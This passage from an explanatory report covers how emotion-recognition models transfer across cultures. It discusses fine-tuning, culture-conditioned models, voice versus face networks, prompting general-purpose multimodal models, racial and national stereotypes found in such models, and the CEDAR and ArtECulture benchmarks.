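The developer can also use a small set of ratings to correct the model's outputs, replacing each prediction *ŷ* with *a* + *bŷ* and choosing *a* and *b* to fit the ratings. If predictions are 0.2 too high, subtracting 0.2 recovers the CCC lost to the shift. But this correction can't teach the model what a cue means in the target culture, such as that a gasp is a threat. For that, the developer has to fine-tune the model by continuing its training on rated recordings from that culture, as Halmai and Gosztolya did when they adapted an English speech model to Mandarin.

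Karas's results suggest how much local labels help, though he didn't test fine-tuning. A model trained on a random quarter of the labelled Hungarian training data, about 17 minutes, scored 0.529 for arousal and 0.484 for valence on the Hungarian test set. The adversarial model, trained on 93 minutes of labelled German recordings and 68 minutes of unlabelled Hungarian ones, did slightly better on arousal (0.546) but worse on valence (0.443). Five people could rate 17 minutes of recordings on both scales in under three hours of combined work. The comparison somewhat overstates how well such a small set would do in practice, because Karas drew it from the whole training set and also used rated validation recordings to decide when to stop training. A company that rated only a few speakers would probably get worse results.

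With labels from several cultures, a developer can build a culture-conditioned model, whose predictions can vary by culture. One option is to add the culture to the inputs. In the simplest model, which predicts *wx* + *b* from a measurement *x*, this lets *b* vary by culture, so the model can learn that Hungarian raters give lower numbers overall. The model also needs a different *w* for each culture to learn that a gasp signals fear in one place and a threat in another. A deep network that receives the culture alongside the measurements can learn both kinds of difference.

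Another option is a shared encoder with separate outputs for each culture, as in the network that Brooks and colleagues trained on faces from six countries. Karas built a smaller network of this kind for the vocal bursts in the A-VB contest. In the contest's training data, Chinese listeners heard mainly excitement in many sounds that listeners elsewhere heard as amusement, and mainly horror in many that others heard as fear. Separate outputs can represent such differences, whereas a model with only one output for each emotion produces the same prediction for a given sound in every country.

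Such models need ratings from every culture they serve. Karas's network predicted American ratings about as well as it predicted the pooled ratings, but it did worse on ratings from China, South Africa and Venezuela. He thinks the main cause is probably the shortage of Chinese and Venezuelan speakers, though that can't explain the result for South Africa, which had the most speakers.

### Whether to ignore culture or represent it

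Adversarial training aims to make a person's culture irrelevant to the prediction, while a culture-conditioned model uses it. The first approach makes sense when recordings from different cultures differ in ways unrelated to emotion, such as the webcams used or the usual pitch of the speakers' voices, but it is a mistake when the same movement means different things across cultures or when raters in two countries judge it differently.

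Whether a model should use the speaker's culture depends partly on the universality hypothesis. If people everywhere made the same expressions for the same emotions and raters judged them in the same way, the culture would add no useful information once the recording equipment was accounted for. If dialect theory is right, expressions vary somewhat between cultures, so the culture helps the model interpret them. Developers can hide the type of equipment from the model while keeping separate outputs for each culture. This works only if the equipment varies within each culture, since otherwise hiding the equipment also hides the culture.

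A recogniser that represents culture, unlike one that ignores it, needs each person's culture as an input. The Budapest call centre would have to ask its callers, or guess from their names and accents. A wrong guess would select the wrong model, and a Chinese woman who grew up in Budapest may fit neither the Chinese nor the Hungarian setting. Even a correct setting describes only the average member of a group.

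### Better encoders when there are no target recordings

A developer with no recordings from the target culture can still start from a better encoder. When Karas replaced a small audio network with wav2vec 2.0, already trained on emotion in English speech, his German-trained voice models improved greatly on the Chinese speakers, with the best score rising from 0.121 to 0.325 for arousal and from 0.210 to 0.405 for valence.

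These models also provide a newer test of the AVEC organisers' claim that the face transfers better than the voice. The table compares wav2vec 2.0 with a face network, using the same kind of model for both and no adaptation. "Same culture" means the test speakers come from the same culture as the training data.

| Trained on | Measurements | Arousal, same culture | Arousal, Chinese | Valence, same culture | Valence, Chinese |
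|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germans | Voice | 0.527 | 0.325 | 0.581 | 0.405 |
| Germans | Face | 0.584 | 0.454 | 0.649 | 0.418 |
| Hungarians | Voice | 0.418 | 0.145 | 0.403 | 0.141 |
| Hungarians | Face | 0.508 | 0.517 | 0.529 | 0.328 |

The face models kept a larger share of their score in three of the four comparisons. The exception was valence for the German-trained models, where the voice model kept 70% and the face model 64%. These results support the organisers' comparison better than their own baseline did, because the voice models start from respectable scores. But the soundtrack still contained both friends' voices, which Karas acknowledges was a disadvantage for the voice models. And on Chinese valence, the German-trained voice model came within 0.013 of the face model, which means that much of the gap in the 2019 baseline was due to its methods.

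### Asking a general-purpose model

General-purpose multimodal models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, accept images, and in some cases sound or video, together with a written instruction (a prompt). A user can upload a photograph and ask how the person seems to feel, without training anything. *Reading Smiles* (2025) notes that several of these models can identify basic emotions in faces without having been trained for it. The user can also name the person's culture in the prompt, which makes the model culture-conditioned without any new labels, provided that it has already learned how the culture differs.

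Scores for these models depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits, which four psychology experts had rated on 40 emotions. The benchmark's standard prompt requires exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detects only three must add 22 more. With that prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts no better than a random baseline. A fixed number of emotions could also distort a comparison between cultures if, say, raters in one country tended to name fewer emotions per face.

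Models may also rely on the wrong cues. *Reading Smiles* examines visible teeth, which a model may use as a shortcut for happiness. This shortcut would work poorly in a culture where people smile with their mouths closed.

Neither *Chehre* (2026) nor *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* compares people from different cultures. *Chehre*, a dataset for testing video models on synthetic faces, leaves the effect of the face's apparent ethnicity to future work. The other study tested three Gemini models on acted movements and voices, and found a positivity bias and differences between movement and voice.

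*The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* provides a more direct comparison for conventional software. It tested two ready-made programs on photographs whose expression human raters had agreed on unanimously. FaceReader classified 100% of the Caucasian faces correctly but only 85% of the East Asian ones. DeepFace scored 87% and 71%. Because the raters were unanimous, ambiguous expressions probably don't explain the gap. But the two groups of photographs came from different databases, so differences in lighting or in the instructions given to the actors may account for some of it.

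### Stereotypes about race and nationality

A prompted model might also judge a face partly by the person's apparent race. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) looked for such associations in a huge public collection of captioned images, the kind of data these models learn from. The links between emotion and race were subtle and depended on the software used to measure them, although Indian faces were disproportionately associated with fear and surprise. The links between emotion and gender were stronger, with men overrepresented among angry faces and women among happy ones.

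*Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested the models themselves by asking them yes-or-no questions about people in photographs, such as whether the person is affectionate. It compared the probability of "yes" across racial and other groups, and reports strong statistical evidence of differences in all the models. But being affectionate is a lasting trait, and a model could be biased in judging traits without being biased in judging whether someone is smiling.

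Language models show a clearer racial pattern when there is no face in the input. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) had models simulate how people of different races would feel about news headlines. In 82 of the 84 statistically significant comparisons between Black and White personas, the models gave the Black persona more negative feelings. The difference was nearly as large for headlines unrelated to race, immigration or policing. Showing a model the same expression on faces of different races could test whether such expectations also change how it reads a Black person's face.

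Naming a nationality can have a similar effect. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) assigned nationalities to language models and found that the models distributed shame, fear and joy unevenly across regions. The models' answers differed notably from people's own, especially for negative emotions.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a survey that 598 people had already taken. European Americans had reported expressing emotions that assert the self, such as pride, more than emotions that connect people, such as friendliness. Latin Americans had reported the opposite. All six models' answers showed the Latin American pattern for both groups. Their answers also matched the human results better when the questions for Latin Americans were in English instead of Spanish. So if a prompt says that a speaker is American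 or Mexican, the model may apply a mistaken idea of how people from that country express themselves.

### What pictures and stories evoke

Two benchmarks from 2026, CEDAR and ArtECulture, test whether models can identify which emotions a scene or picture evokes in different cultures. This is a different task from reading a person's expression. A model could correctly associate white lanterns with mourning in East Asia and still misjudge a Chinese woman's smile.

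*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, January 2026) introduces CEDAR, a test that describes everyday situations in seven languages and asks what the person in them would feel. At least five native speakers of each language chose the answers from 14 emotions. The best of 17 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the majority answer in 47.31% of the text-only cases and 41.10% of those with an image. These scores are low partly because the researchers kept only situations for which models had predicted different emotions in different languages. Prompting in the local language didn't reliably help. Gemma3-27B matched 30.46% of the Japanese answers when prompted in Japanese, 39.30% when prompted in Arabic and 44.14% when prompted in English.

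In *ArtECulture*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) collected reactions to 6,792 artworks from native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic. The most common emotion was the same in all three groups for only 13.6% of the artworks. This figure probably overstates the cultural differences, since each group averaged about 4.5 ratings per artwork and two panels from the same country would also sometimes disagree. The best of 16 prompted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, correctly predicted a group's most common emotion 49.88% of the time, and every model did best on the English speakers' reactions.

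The researchers then tried two ways to supply the missing knowledge. They expanded the prompt with facts about what objects such as the moon evoke in each culture, and they fine-tuned models on labelled artworks with the culture named in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for one model, Qwen3.6-27B.

| Version | English | Chinese | Arabic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
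| Prompt alone | 57.58 | 38.73 | 38.00 | 44.77 |
| With randomly chosen facts | 57.58 | 55.08 | 35.49 | 49.39 |
| With facts about another culture | 54.93 | 53.61 | 41.68 | 50.07 |
| With facts about the right culture | 58.76 | 63.92 | 44.18 | 55.62 |
| Fine-tuned | 67.16 | 76.88 | 61.56 | 68.53 |

Facts about the right culture raised the overall score by 10.85 points, but randomly chosen facts raised it by 4.62, so knowledge of the particular culture accounts for only a little over half of the gain. Chen and colleagues think that any added facts push the model towards the emotions common in the benchmark. Even with no added facts, asking about Chinese viewers in English instead of Chinese raised the score from 38.73% to 49.63%.

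Fine-tuning worked much better than adding facts. The fine-tuned model predicted an artwork's most common emotion among Chinese raters about as often as an individual rater chose it (76% on average). Its score on the illustrated part of CEDAR, which it had not trained on, rose from 28.66% to 42.50% in the three shared languages, so the improvement was not limited to one benchmark. But the training set contained 73,785 human annotations, and the model's explanations for its answers became shorter and less convincing.
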